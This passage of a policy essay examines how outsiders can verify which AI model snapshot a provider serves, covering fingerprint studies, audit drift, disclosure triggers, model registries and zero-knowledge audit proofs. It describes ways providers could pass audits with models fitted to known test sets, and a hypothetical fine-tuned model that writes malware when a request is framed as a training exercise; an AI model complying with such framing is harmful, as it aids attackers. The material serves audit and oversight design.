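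One of the hosts, Replicate, uses a better identifier. It labels each deployment with a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can note the hash and request the same version later. Abraham and Bucknall think this is enough to verify that the evaluated version and the one served later are identical bit for bit. But Replicate computes and reports the hash, so a customer without the files has to trust Replicate, much as a casino inspector using GAT has to trust the slot machine.

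Hosting can also change how a model behaves. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own API doesn't have that filter. Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it serves OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which serves the same weights, does not. An evaluation of one service may therefore not apply to another that uses the same weights.

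Outsiders could run their own tests, but the terms of service of six of the nine providers either ban benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that could cover it. Cohere, which earned the largest share of the points available to it, explicitly bans benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for non-commercial testers who act in good faith, explain their methods and notify the provider. Testers would have to give notice after the tests, because a provider notified earlier could recognise the tester's account and treat it specially.

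### OpenAI's system_fingerprint field

OpenAI includes a system_fingerprint field with some of its responses. According to OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), the field identifies the combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings that produced the answer, which appears to be what an outsider needs. OpenAI said that infrastructure updates might change the value a few times a year.

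Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these values between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. Four of the names referred to dated snapshots, and the other two were the aliases gpt-4o and gpt-4.1. They sent the same prompt in batches of 100, from one account and with fixed settings, so that any variation had to come from OpenAI.

If each snapshot had run on a single fixed setup, all its responses would have had the same value. Instead, the most common value for each of the six snapshots covered at most 18.8% of its responses. The highest share was for gpt-4o-2024-05-13, which returned 37 different values. The snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 returned 163, and the most common covered 8.4% of its responses.

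These results don't show that OpenAI changed the weights. The fingerprint can change when any part of the combination changes, and a large provider runs copies of a model on many servers, which may have different chips or software. Two requests sent a minute apart could reach different servers and return different values even if both servers had loaded the same weights. This is much more likely than OpenAI having used 163 versions of one snapshot's weights in two months. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what goes into the field, so an outsider can't distinguish a change of weights from a change of server.

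The field is therefore useless as a reference value. An auditor who recorded the most common value for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 would get a mismatch more than nine times out of ten and learn nothing from it. A match would also prove little, because OpenAI fills in the field itself. The values did carry some information about the model. The gpt-4o alias shared 121 of its 137 values with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two dated versions of GPT-4o, which fits OpenAI's statement that the alias pointed to the August version. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer Responses API.

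Ristea and Mavroudis suggest two better sources of evidence. One is a signed statement from a trusted execution environment (TEE), which needs the provider's cooperation. The other is a fixed set of prompts that outsiders can send repeatedly, without the provider's help, to see whether the answers change.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheaper method for this kind of monitoring. The method finds prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between possible next tokens (words or parts of words), because even a slight change to the model can then change which token is most likely. It needs only the model's output and costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method of that kind.

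Such a test can show that something has changed but not what. If it is sensitive enough to detect slight retraining, it may also react to new server software. A provider that knew the prompts could tune a new version to answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore recommend publishing one set of prompts so that others can repeat the check, and keeping a second set secret and replacing it regularly.

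### A fairness audit repeated after a year

A change in a model's answers doesn't necessarily change an audit's result. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same fairness audit three times over 13 months to test whether it does.

Each model played a venture capital investor. It read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. Each comparison kept the pitch the same and varied the founder's name and university, to measure how much each affected the decision. One run consisted of 5,400 calls, 25 for each of 216 founder profiles. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in all.

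By the second round, only one of the four original models was still available under its old identifier: gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, which also appears in the fingerprint study. In 2025 it offered founders from elite universities about €17,000 more on average than other founders. A year later that gap was about €13,000, and an advantage for founders with French names had disappeared.

In a joint test of nine such effects, the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). No single change was statistically significant under the strictest test, which treats the 36 founder names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the sample. When Facchini repeated the audit five weeks after the second round, the preference for elite universities was almost the same size, so ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

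The prompts were identical in both years, so the change, if real, must have come from OpenAI's side. Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI altered the weights, the filters or the servers. A registered hash could have shown whether the weights differed, if someone could check it against the files on OpenAI's servers.

The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs of the standard pitch, across five providers, but it took different forms. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its successor widened that gap to 33 points. Among founders who received money, the gap in amounts fell from about €30,000 to about €9,000, so an auditor who looked only at amounts would have reported an improvement.

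Providers decide how long an audit stays relevant, and they may give little warning. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026 and announced on 8 October that it was sending requests for that model to gemini-3.8-flash. An audit of gemini-3.7-flash from September then no longer described the model served under that name. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less, but it gave three months for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. None of the contracts Facchini examined guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. New York City, by comparison, accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year.

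Facchini uses a theory called evidence anchoring to explain the problem. Under this theory, how long an audit result remains useful depends on whether the audited property belongs to one model or to a class of models, and on who controls changes to the audited model. The preference for elite universities seems to belong to the class, but the evidence comes from a single model that the provider can alter or withdraw.

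Facchini proposes two remedies. Auditors could test a property across a provider's successive models, so that the finding would still apply after any one of them is replaced. Alternatively, regulators could require providers to keep pinned versions stable, give notice of changes and state in every response which model produced it. A change would then trigger a new audit, regardless of when the last one took place.

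Auditing a class of models works better for some findings than for others. The preference for elite universities probably comes from training data that many models share, so finding it in five models is a reason to expect it in a sixth. Refusals of dangerous requests depend more on each company's later training and filters, so a good result for one version is weaker evidence about the next. The version record has the same weakness as system_fingerprint, which is that the provider writes it.

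Facchini developed the main hypotheses after collecting the first two rounds of data and repeated each model's run only once. The study is therefore better evidence that an audit can go out of date within a year than of how quickly audits usually go out of date.

Companies that build on hosted models could do some of the checking themselves. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes that these companies write down how the model must behave, test each update against those rules and block any update that fails. As with medical devices built on hosted models, this works only if the provider keeps the old snapshot available in the meantime.

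### Which changes providers would have to disclose

Customers and auditors can't plan new tests around changes they don't hear about, and laws that require disclosure of "material" or "substantial" changes often leave those words vague. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing them with three kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
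| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move past a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a part such as the system prompt, misuse filter, routing rules or tools | Log and disclose the change within a set period |

The component trigger would cover changes that a hash of the weights can't reveal. Facchini notes that Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. Anthropic disclosed that change, but its documentation allows it to alter the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic without changing the model ID. This proposal would require it to log changes to the router and classifiers.

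The drift trigger might have caught the flattering GPT-4o update, but only if some of the prompts had invited flattery.

The three duties also add little work for small changes. Rewording a system prompt would normally need only a log entry, which can be made after the change, so an urgent fix wouldn't have to wait.

Providers would still have to run the prompt sets after updates, keep a dated log of their components and pay for a new safety evaluation whenever a result crossed the capability threshold. They would also lose some freedom to adjust their products quietly, and the log would give regulators more to question. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist for these reasons. They point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have similar rules, but they don't estimate what the rules they propose would cost.

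Much of the cost depends on the thresholds, which regulators would set. Facchini's results suggest that choosing them will be hard. Over five weeks, Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations under the same identifier, and Facchini couldn't tell whether the model had changed or the increase was noise. A threshold low enough to catch a shift of that size might often make providers document random variation.

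Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a component. If every difference between servers counted, providers would probably be filing notices constantly, given that one snapshot had 163 fingerprints. Abraham and Bucknall's list includes routing policies and computing budgets but not chips or serving software. Using their list would keep the log readable, but it would leave out one possible cause of the change Facchini found in gpt-4.1.

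Providers could tune their models to known prompts here too, so Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or letting approved outsiders hold private ones, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. Abraham and Bucknall designed the triggers for hosted services, where one company controls the deployment. They leave open how the duties would apply to the many other companies that can modify and serve a model once its developer publishes the weights.

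## National registries of AI models

A provider that keeps its own change log can edit it. A government could keep the record instead, as governments already do for companies, medicines and chemicals.

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued for a national registry in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. They objected that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose. They proposed requiring developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4 to register them and confidentially describe their size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The weights would stay with the developer. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. A developer that gave deceptive information could lose its registration and therefore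 the right to sell the model.

The proposal's precedents were the registration of companies, securities dealers, handlers of nuclear material and laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens. Those registers mainly establish who is responsible for something risky, which may be why the proposal includes little on how to distinguish one version of a model from another.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), who include Hadfield, worked out a much fuller design in *AI Model Registries*. A developer would have to register a model before giving the public access to it if any of these were true:

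- Its training used at least 10^26 operations.
- Its training data contained at least 10^14 tokens.
- It uses at least 10^12 parameters at a time when running.
- Its training used at least 10^23 operations, and it either learned mainly from data about a high-risk field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or has made it easier for people to enter one.

They chose the numbers to exclude every model deployed before 2024. They considered earlier registration, since pesticide makers register their products before manufacturing them and nuclear plants face review from the design stage. But a developer can't report a model's capabilities before training it, and many experimental models never reach the public.

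The entry would give the company's legal details, the name and status of each version, and the model's size, training compute, data and general architecture. It would also cover security, monitoring and the results of any evaluations the developer had run. Only approved officials could read the full entry, but anyone could look up whether a model was registered. The FDA similarly publishes the approval status of drugs while keeping proprietary data confidential.

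### Names and numbers instead of a hash

Neither proposal requires a hash or any other value computed from the weights. McKernon and colleagues come closer, because their registry would give each model a unique identifier and issue the developer a digital certificate and a stamp to display. They compare this to the certificates behind the padlock symbol in a web browser. A browser can check that a website holds the secret key belonging to its certificate, but a customer who sees the stamp on an AI product cannot make a comparable check, so a developer could register one set of weights and serve another under the same stamp.

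The numbers in the entry wouldn't identify the weights either. McKernon and colleagues would accept figures for size and compute within 10% of the true value, and figures for training data within 5%. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then uses another 10^24 to make it refuse fewer requests. The number of parameters stays the same and the compute rises by half a percent, so the original entry fits both versions, and so would the EU's documentation.

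The rule for updates that McKernon and colleagues propose has a similar gap. OpenAI first described GPT-3 as a family of eight models, which later grew to at least fifty. To avoid requiring a full filing for each model, McKernon and colleagues borrow from the FDA, which lets one entry cover a drug sold in several strengths. A new version of a model would need a full submission if it exceeded the best in its family by about 20% in size, compute, training data or a dangerous capability, or if enough time had passed. Otherwise the developer would report only the new version's name. Developers would also confirm or correct their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues thought the quarterly reports that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 would be too burdensome.

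This rule is sensible for tracking how powerful models are becoming, but a model can become less safe without becoming more powerful. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users would have required at most a new name. A version with its refusals removed might also not require a full submission, unless the capability tests measured what the model was willing to do as well as what it could do.

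### What China and New York register

China has had a national filing system for algorithms since March 2022. McKernon and colleagues say it is designed mainly to manage the effect of algorithms on public opinion. It covers algorithms that generate content or that could influence or mobilise the public. Within ten days of launch, a provider must file its name, the form of the service, the type of algorithm, the field in which it is used and a safety self-assessment. The provider must report any changes within ten working days and display its filing number on its website or app.

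Rules that took effect in August 2023 extended filing to public generative AI services and added a security assessment. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, publishes lists of these services with the model's name, the company and the date. A model could be retrained without changing any of these details, so the filing identifies a service and the name of its model, but not a specific snapshot of that model.

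New York's system starts on 1 January 2027, when the state's RAISE Act takes effect. The governor signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Companies must register if they have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

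*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires large frontier AI companies to file their names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, but nothing about their models. A company must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if the details change materially or it transfers ownership of a frontier model. Even after a transfer, the new filing need not mention the model. The state will publish a list of registered companies, and can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information, a trivial sum for companies of this size.

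Developers will publish information about individual models on their own websites. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a transparency report for each new or "substantially modified" model. Large developers set their own criteria for a substantial modification, as they do under California's SB 53. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to publish a required document and up to $3 million for each later one. In November she announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

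Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. A report must include the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the report to name the model or version, though officials can presumably ask. McKernon and colleagues wanted a registry partly so that governments could match incidents to models, which they can't do with a list of companies.

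| | China's filings | New York's registration | The 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it registers | An algorithm or service | A company | A family of models with named versions |
| How it identifies the entry | Filing number, company and service or model name | Company names, addresses and owners | Registry number and version name |
| When updates are due | Within ten working days of a change to the filed details | Every two years, on a material change or when a model changes hands | Twice a year, with a full submission after a large increase in capability |
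| What the public can look up | Filed services and their numbers | Registered companies | Whether a model is registered |
| Hash or commitment among the listed details | No | No | No |

The EU's database of high-risk systems doesn't require one either.

### An entry for each snapshot

To support audits, a registry would need a separate entry for every snapshot that reaches users. The developer would file a commitment to the weights before the audit, and the registry itself would timestamp the filing to prevent backdating. A plain hash would be enough for an open-weight model. Separate commitments could cover the misuse filter and the system prompt.

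Each entry would link to the evaluations of that snapshot, and each signed evaluation report would include the commitment. Government testers could add their own evaluations. In November, New York's governor announced a centre that will study whether AI systems are secure and whether people can manipulate them, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026).

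The entry would also name the snapshot's parent, the one its developer started from, and list any registered models derived from the snapshot. McKernon and colleagues already include a status field that shows whether a version is on the market or recalled. A dated history would be more useful, with officials adding each change and keeping the earlier ones. The registry would also record which snapshot each product name referred to on each date. A customer could then search by name and date, and someone with an open-weight model's files could search by hash.

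The table below is an illustration. The companies, models and entries are invented.

| | Entry 4101 | Entry 4188 | Entry 4203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Larkfield | Larkfield | Castor Legal |
| Snapshot | Heron, original version | Heron, fine-tuned to refuse fewer harmless requests | Heron, fine-tuned again for legal work |
| Commitment begins | 9c41 | 51be | e07a |
| Parent | None | 4101 | 4188 |
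| Outside evaluation | Passed cyberattack tests, 20 March | None | None |
| Status history | Registered 1 March; released 2 April; replaced 15 June; restored 11 September | Registered 10 June; released 15 June; withdrawn 11 September | Registered 8 July; released 20 July; parent withdrawn 11 September |

Larkfield commits to Heron on 1 March, and an auditor then chooses the test questions and signs a report on 20 March. In June Larkfield fine-tunes the model. The change is small, but the weights are different, so the new version gets its own entry and the auditor's report doesn't carry over. A bank that checks the name "Heron" every morning sees on 15 June that the name now refers to a version no outsider has tested. The bank can then ask Larkfield to keep serving it the audited version.

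In September a researcher finds that the fine-tuned version will write malware if the user calls the request a training exercise. Larkfield withdraws it and restores the original. The March report applies again straight away, provided that the filters and system prompt are also the ones the auditor tested. The registry warns Castor Legal, whose model may have inherited the fault. Castor's own training might have removed it, so the model's entry shows a warning rather than a withdrawal until somebody tests the model. In November, police investigating an attack on 3 August look up "Heron" in the registry for that date and find entry 4188.

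The police would still be relying on Larkfield's statement about what it was serving in August, which a registry can preserve but not verify.

### Objections to registering snapshots

McKernon and colleagues thought that a new entry for every iteration would burden developers and officials, which is true of the long entries they had in mind. A short entry needs only a commitment, a parent and a date, and software could file it automatically. If nine providers each had ten products changing as often as "deepseek-chat", the registry would receive fewer than 600 entries a year. Full evaluations could remain much rarer, and entries without one would be marked as such.

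A company comparing dozens of versions in a day could combine their hashes in a hash tree and file only the root, then reveal the relevant part of the tree if an investigator needed it. A model that kept learning while people used it would be much harder to register, because its weights would keep changing. The registry could record it at intervals, but each entry would soon be out of date.

Confidentiality is a bigger problem for descriptions of models than for commitments. McKernon and colleagues point out that governments also lose sensitive data, citing the 2015 theft of 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management. A thief who stole a list of randomised commitments would learn almost nothing about the weights. The registration dates could still reveal that a company was about to release a model, so the registry should probably keep each entry private until launch.

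Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. A commitment in each report would show which reports covered the same model snapshot.

Openly released models fit a registry less well. Registering the original is easy, since anyone can hash the published files. But withdrawing its registration can only warn people, because they keep the copies they have downloaded. Thousands of them may also publish modified versions. McKernon and colleagues count fine-tuning towards a model's training compute and want every developer of a qualifying model to have a registered legal entity. Read literally, this could require a student who fine-tunes a very large open model and offers it to the public to form a company first. Under the 2023 proposal,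 people who used the student's version without checking the registry might be breaking the law.

The duty could instead fall on companies that serve modified models to many users, with voluntary registration for everyone else. This would leave out most modified copies, including some altered specifically to remove refusals. Users who want the model an auditor tested can check a registry to find out whether a file is a different one, but a registry does little to stop people who prefer an untested model from using it.

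Some critics will see registration as the start of licensing, and the proposals give them reason to. Hadfield and colleagues call registration a foundational step for policymakers who want licences. McKernon and colleagues say they don't intend a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing and mandatory off switches among the things a registry could make possible. New York's governor has said the state could require a "kill switch" (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In China, Baidu waited for official approval before opening its Ernie Bot to the general public in August 2023, although the rules call the process filing.

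A registry differs from a licensing system in that officials cannot refuse a model. A law could require the office to accept every complete entry within a few days and allow it to remove an entry only for false information, subject to appeal. A later legislature could change those rules. But recording a model's hash gives the office no additional power to refuse the model, so the fear of licensing is a better argument against the ban on unregistered models than against recording hashes.

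### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment), Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that regulation should target companies rather than models. Their proposed rules would apply to a company once it spends enough on advanced AI, for instance $1 billion a year on research and development.

They argue in part that thresholds based on training compute miss important models. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding within months, probably without reaching 10^26 operations. Compute is also hard to measure. Developers restart failed training runs and use one model to generate data for another, and it isn't obvious which of those operations count toward the new model's total. A company might choose a way of counting that keeps it just under the threshold.

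They also argue that many risks don't belong to any single model, so they wouldn't appear in a registry of weights. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from spies, let an employee sabotage its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models that together are more dangerous than one large one.

Their objection most relevant to registries is that nobody can satisfactorily define a new model. Requiring a major disclosure for every small change to the weights would be unworkable, but a looser definition could miss the changes that matter. They propose that companies report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities they have found, and disclose any major decision likely to increase the risks, whether or not the company calls the result a new model.

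Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to avoid the threshold. They reply that courts and banking regulators already have ways of treating such companies as one, and that there are few frontier developers to watch. The second, which they find harder, is that rules for the largest companies won't be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to small developers. They admit that they have no very good answer for the smaller ones.

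The case for choosing whom to regulate by company is strong, but the case for doing without a record of model snapshots is much weaker. A company that reports a dangerous capability still has to identify which of its models has it, and an official reading the report six months later needs to know whether customers are using that model. Registering cryptographic commitments to model weights also avoids most of the difficulty of defining a new model. Any change to the weights creates a new entry, but the entry is short, and whether the changed model needs a new evaluation can depend on risk.

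The two approaches could therefore work together, with company size determining who must register and the hash determining what goes in each entry. New York is fairly close to this, since its law selects companies partly by revenue and its new office can require more information than the statute lists. If the office added a commitment for each served snapshot to the form, the existing rule on material changes might require companies to update their filings whenever they replaced a snapshot. A developer could argue that a small fine-tune isn't material, so the office would do better to state in its rules that every new snapshot counts as material.

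## Audits that keep the weights secret

A commitment in a registry shows that a developer had settled on a set of weights by a certain date, but not whether the model is any good. That requires testing, but many companies won't give outsiders the weights. With a zero-knowledge proof or a trusted execution environment (TEE), an auditor can test the committed model without receiving the weights.

*MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (Agrawal, Gascón and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a service that recommends diets or exercise. A regulator checks that the model's advice isn't harmful and signs a commitment to the model, and users can then confirm that their recommendations come from that model. In one experiment, changing a single parameter of a fair model made it unfair but more accurate. A company could therefore have a commercial reason to replace a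 certified model with an almost identical one.

### Certifying an insurer's model

Luck and colleagues use the example of an insurance company whose model decides whether to approve claims. Suppose the auditor wants the model to get at most 5% of claims wrong, and sets the pass mark at 7% to allow for chance. The audit would go like this:

1. The insurer sends the auditor a randomised commitment to the model.
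2. The auditor picks 10,000 claims at random, has independent experts decide each one, and sends the claims and the correct decisions to the insurer.
3. The insurer runs the model on the claims and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model got at most 7% of them wrong.
4. The auditor checks the proof and signs the commitment.
5. When a customer makes a claim, the insurer sends the decision with a second kind of proof, which shows that the model behind the signed commitment produced it.

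In symbols, let h be the model, ρ the random string in the commitment, c the commitment, and S the auditor's n claims, each consisting of a claim x and its correct decision y. In step 3 the insurer proves that it knows an h and a ρ for which

c = Commit(h; ρ) and (1/n) · Σ 1[h(x) ≠ y] ≤ 0.07

The expression 1[h(x) ≠ y] equals 1 when the model decides a claim wrongly and 0 otherwise, so summing it over S counts the mistakes. The full statement means that the insurer has a model that matches the commitment, and that this model got at most 7% of these claims wrong. The auditor knows c and S but never learns h or ρ. In step 5, the second condition becomes y = h(x), where x is the customer's own claim and y is the decision the customer received.

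The insurer can keep the random string secret, because the proof shows that the string and the weights match the commitment without revealing either.

To make such a proof, software rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications of whole numbers. For steps that don't fit this form, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, it looks up the result in a table. The insurer commits to an encoded record of the whole calculation, and the auditor's software checks the record at a few random points. The encoding spreads any false step across the record, so a few checks will almost certainly find it, whereas spot checks on a hash tree can easily miss a single changed piece.

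Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built software for a similar audit of a bank's credit-risk model. On a desktop computer, with a test network of 7,800 parameters, the software took about 0.74 seconds to prove one credit decision and 0.15 seconds to check the proof. At that speed, the insurer could prove 10,000 decisions one after another in about two hours. Proving a decision takes roughly 110,000 times as long as making it, but making it takes only a few millionths of a second.

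In their system, any change to the model, even a recalibration, breaks the link to the commitment and invalidates the earlier proofs, which makes it the strictest possible re-approval trigger. They also warn of a "deployment integrity gap", because a company could have one model certified and run another. The proofs in step 5 close this gap only for decisions that come with a proof that somebody checks.

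### Why the commitment comes before the test data

Step 1 has to come before step 2. Luck and colleagues showed in an experiment that a model whose identity is fixed can still score above 99% on an audit set that its developer has already seen and below 30% on fresh data. An insurer that saves money by refusing claims could therefore pass an accuracy audit with a model that wrongly refuses a large share of them.

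In such a case, the proof correctly establishes the model's error rate on S, but the auditor wants to know its error rate on claims in general. The rate on S is good evidence of the general rate only if S is independent of the model and its training data. Once the insurer has committed to the model, it can no longer fit the model to the auditor's claims, so a bad model can pass only by luck.

The auditor can make such a lucky result as unlikely as it wants by using more claims. With 10,000 fresh claims and a pass mark of 7%, a model whose true error rate is 5% or less has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. A model whose true rate is above 9% has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. Models in between could pass or fail, so the signed certificate means "at most 9%". Narrowing that range to between 5% and 7%, so that the certificate means "at most 7%", would take 40,000 claims and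 a pass mark of 6%.

Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for certifying hidden models and found six at least partly vulnerable. Many of the papers didn't specify when the company sees the audit data, or suggested using public datasets, which the company can study in advance. Statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data failed to expose the problem, and a proof that the company had trained the model correctly on its chosen data would also fail to expose it.

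So an auditor shouldn't certify a model on a public benchmark or on a test set that the company has already seen. Each audit needs fresh data, which means experts have to decide another 10,000 claims for every new version of the insurer's model and every retry after a failed audit. The safest choice would be claims that arrive after the insurer has committed to a model, provided the insurer doesn't select them.

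Even then, the result covers only cases like the ones the auditor sampled. This limit is reasonable for insurance, where next month's claims will mostly resemble this month's. It matters much more for a chatbot's refusals, because an attacker will look for requests the auditor didn't think of.

### ZKAudit

In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) tested ZKAudit, an early design covering both training and testing, on small models. The company commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An outsider can then ask the company to compute any function of the data and weights, and the company returns the result with a proof that it used the committed versions. An audit can therefore check more than accuracy, for example whether the training data contained a photographer's pictures.

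They tried it on MobileNet v2, an image classifier with up to about 3.5 million parameters, and on a small recommender system for films. Proving one training step on one image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, while checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. They estimated what several audits would cost at cloud computing prices:

| Audit | Cost |
|---|---|
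| Whether the recommender ranks an item lower than it should, to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 point | $10.59 |
| Whether any of about 1,000 training images resembles a rightsholder's work | $108 |
| How recommendations would change if the training had been different | $8,456 |

The last audit costs so much because the company has to prove the training twice. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare its cost with that of the average financial audit of an S&P 500 company, about $13 million. The comparison favors ZKAudit, since a company of that size would probably use a much larger recommender than one trained on 900,000 film ratings.

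ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture, though not its weights, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no protection against manipulated training data.

### Proofs for large language models

Proofs for language models were very slow until recently. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving a run of the large version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, on only 16 tokens of text took almost nine minutes on an ordinary processor. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* measured an earlier system, zkLLM, which took 388 seconds for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The lighter method it proposes takes a few milliseconds, but each proof contains some of the model's weights, so it wouldn't suit a company that wants to keep them secret.

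In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. According to *Sable*, which describes a rival system, FlashProve has proved answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters. FlashProve hides the weights and handles about 111 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip. Each proof covers up to 1,024 tokens and by default shows only that the model's top choice for the next token was the one reported.

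One token is enough to answer a multiple-choice question. If each of 10,000 questions took up the full 1,024 tokens, proving the answers would take about 26 hours on one H100. Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their models, but if a model used ten times as many parameters per token as Maverick and the time grew in proportion, the test would take about eleven days on one chip or one day on eleven, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

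A provider that proved every answer to every customer would need dozens of times as much hardware as it has now. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

Sable can prove the computation of a complete reply, including the model's random choices between likely tokens. For a model with 32 billion parameters and 4,096 tokens of text, this takes 92.5 seconds on one chip and costs about 6.4 cents. The proof is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and its developers estimate that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable is better suited to showing that a hosting company is running an open-weight model as published.

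Both systems convert the model to a version that uses only whole numbers, so neither proves exactly what a provider normally runs. The conversion avoids the rounding that AI chips do, which can depend on which other requests the chip is handling. Sable's version of one model gave the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. On two other models, its scores on standard knowledge and mathematics tests were within 1.7 percentage points of the original's. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

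An auditor who tests the original model and then accepts proofs about the whole-number version has the same problem as one who tests a quantised copy. The simplest solution is for the auditor to test the whole-number version and the provider to serve it, if customers will accept the small loss of quality.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proving the ordinary service instead. The provider answers as usual and records intermediate results, then proves a random sample of the steps, with an allowance for rounding. The commitment covers hidden prompts and sampling rules as well as weights, so it describes the served system better than a hash of the weights does. At the default settings, however, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation takes about 6.6 times as many samples. The full measurements so far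 are for small models, and proving took 450 seconds for one with 0.6 billion parameters.

Proofs of training like ZKAudit's now also exist for language models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest, answering a challenge about 512 tokens of training took 131 seconds. Committing to the weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. At that rate, committing to a trillion-parameter model would take about a day and a half, which is acceptable once per snapshot. But a frontier model trains on trillions of tokens, so an auditor could check only a tiny part of the training this way.

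### Checking a random sample of answers

Since proving every answer takes so much computation, *IMMACULATE* proposes proving only a few, selected so that the provider can't predict which ones. The provider commits to a reference model in advance. With each answer, it also commits to the scores the model gave to possible next tokens, which takes about a kilobyte per token.

The auditor sends questions that look like any other customer's. As soon as an answer arrives, the auditor identifies itself and asks for a proof. The provider must then rerun the question on the reference model at high precision and prove how far the original scores were from the new ones. Ordinary rounding produces small differences, while a cheaper model produces many large ones.

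In tests, this method caught between 42% and 99% of individual answers from a smaller substitute model, but only between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers from a copy of the right model with its numbers rounded to 8 bits. Even a low detection rate can be enough to expose cheating if the auditor asks many questions. If a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests and the auditor catches 1% of the false answers, about 3,000 questions give a 95% chance of catching at least one. With a 42% detection rate, about 70 questions give the same chance.

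The method slowed the normal service by 1% or less. Answering an audited question took 400 to 900 times as long as usual, but a large provider answers billions of questions a day, so a few thousand slow ones hardly matter. The prototype made its proofs inside a TEE rather than with zero-knowledge cryptography, so these figures don't measure the overhead of a version that avoids trusting a chip maker.

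*IMMACULATE* assumes that a dishonest provider is trying to save money and cheats on at least 10% of requests. If a provider cheated on one request in 1,000, the auditor would need about 300,000 questions at the same 1% detection rate. The tests covered only substitutes that are cheaper to run. A retrained version of the same model, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o, costs as much to run as the original and may give similar scores, so it could be much harder to catch.

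A random sample also does little to reassure someone whose insurance claim has just been refused. The insurer might do better to commit to every decision when making it, and prove the ones that customers dispute. Scaramuzza and colleagues likewise conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs are best for checking individual decisions on demand, while sampling or TEEs are better for a constant stream of answers.

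### Running the audit inside protected hardware

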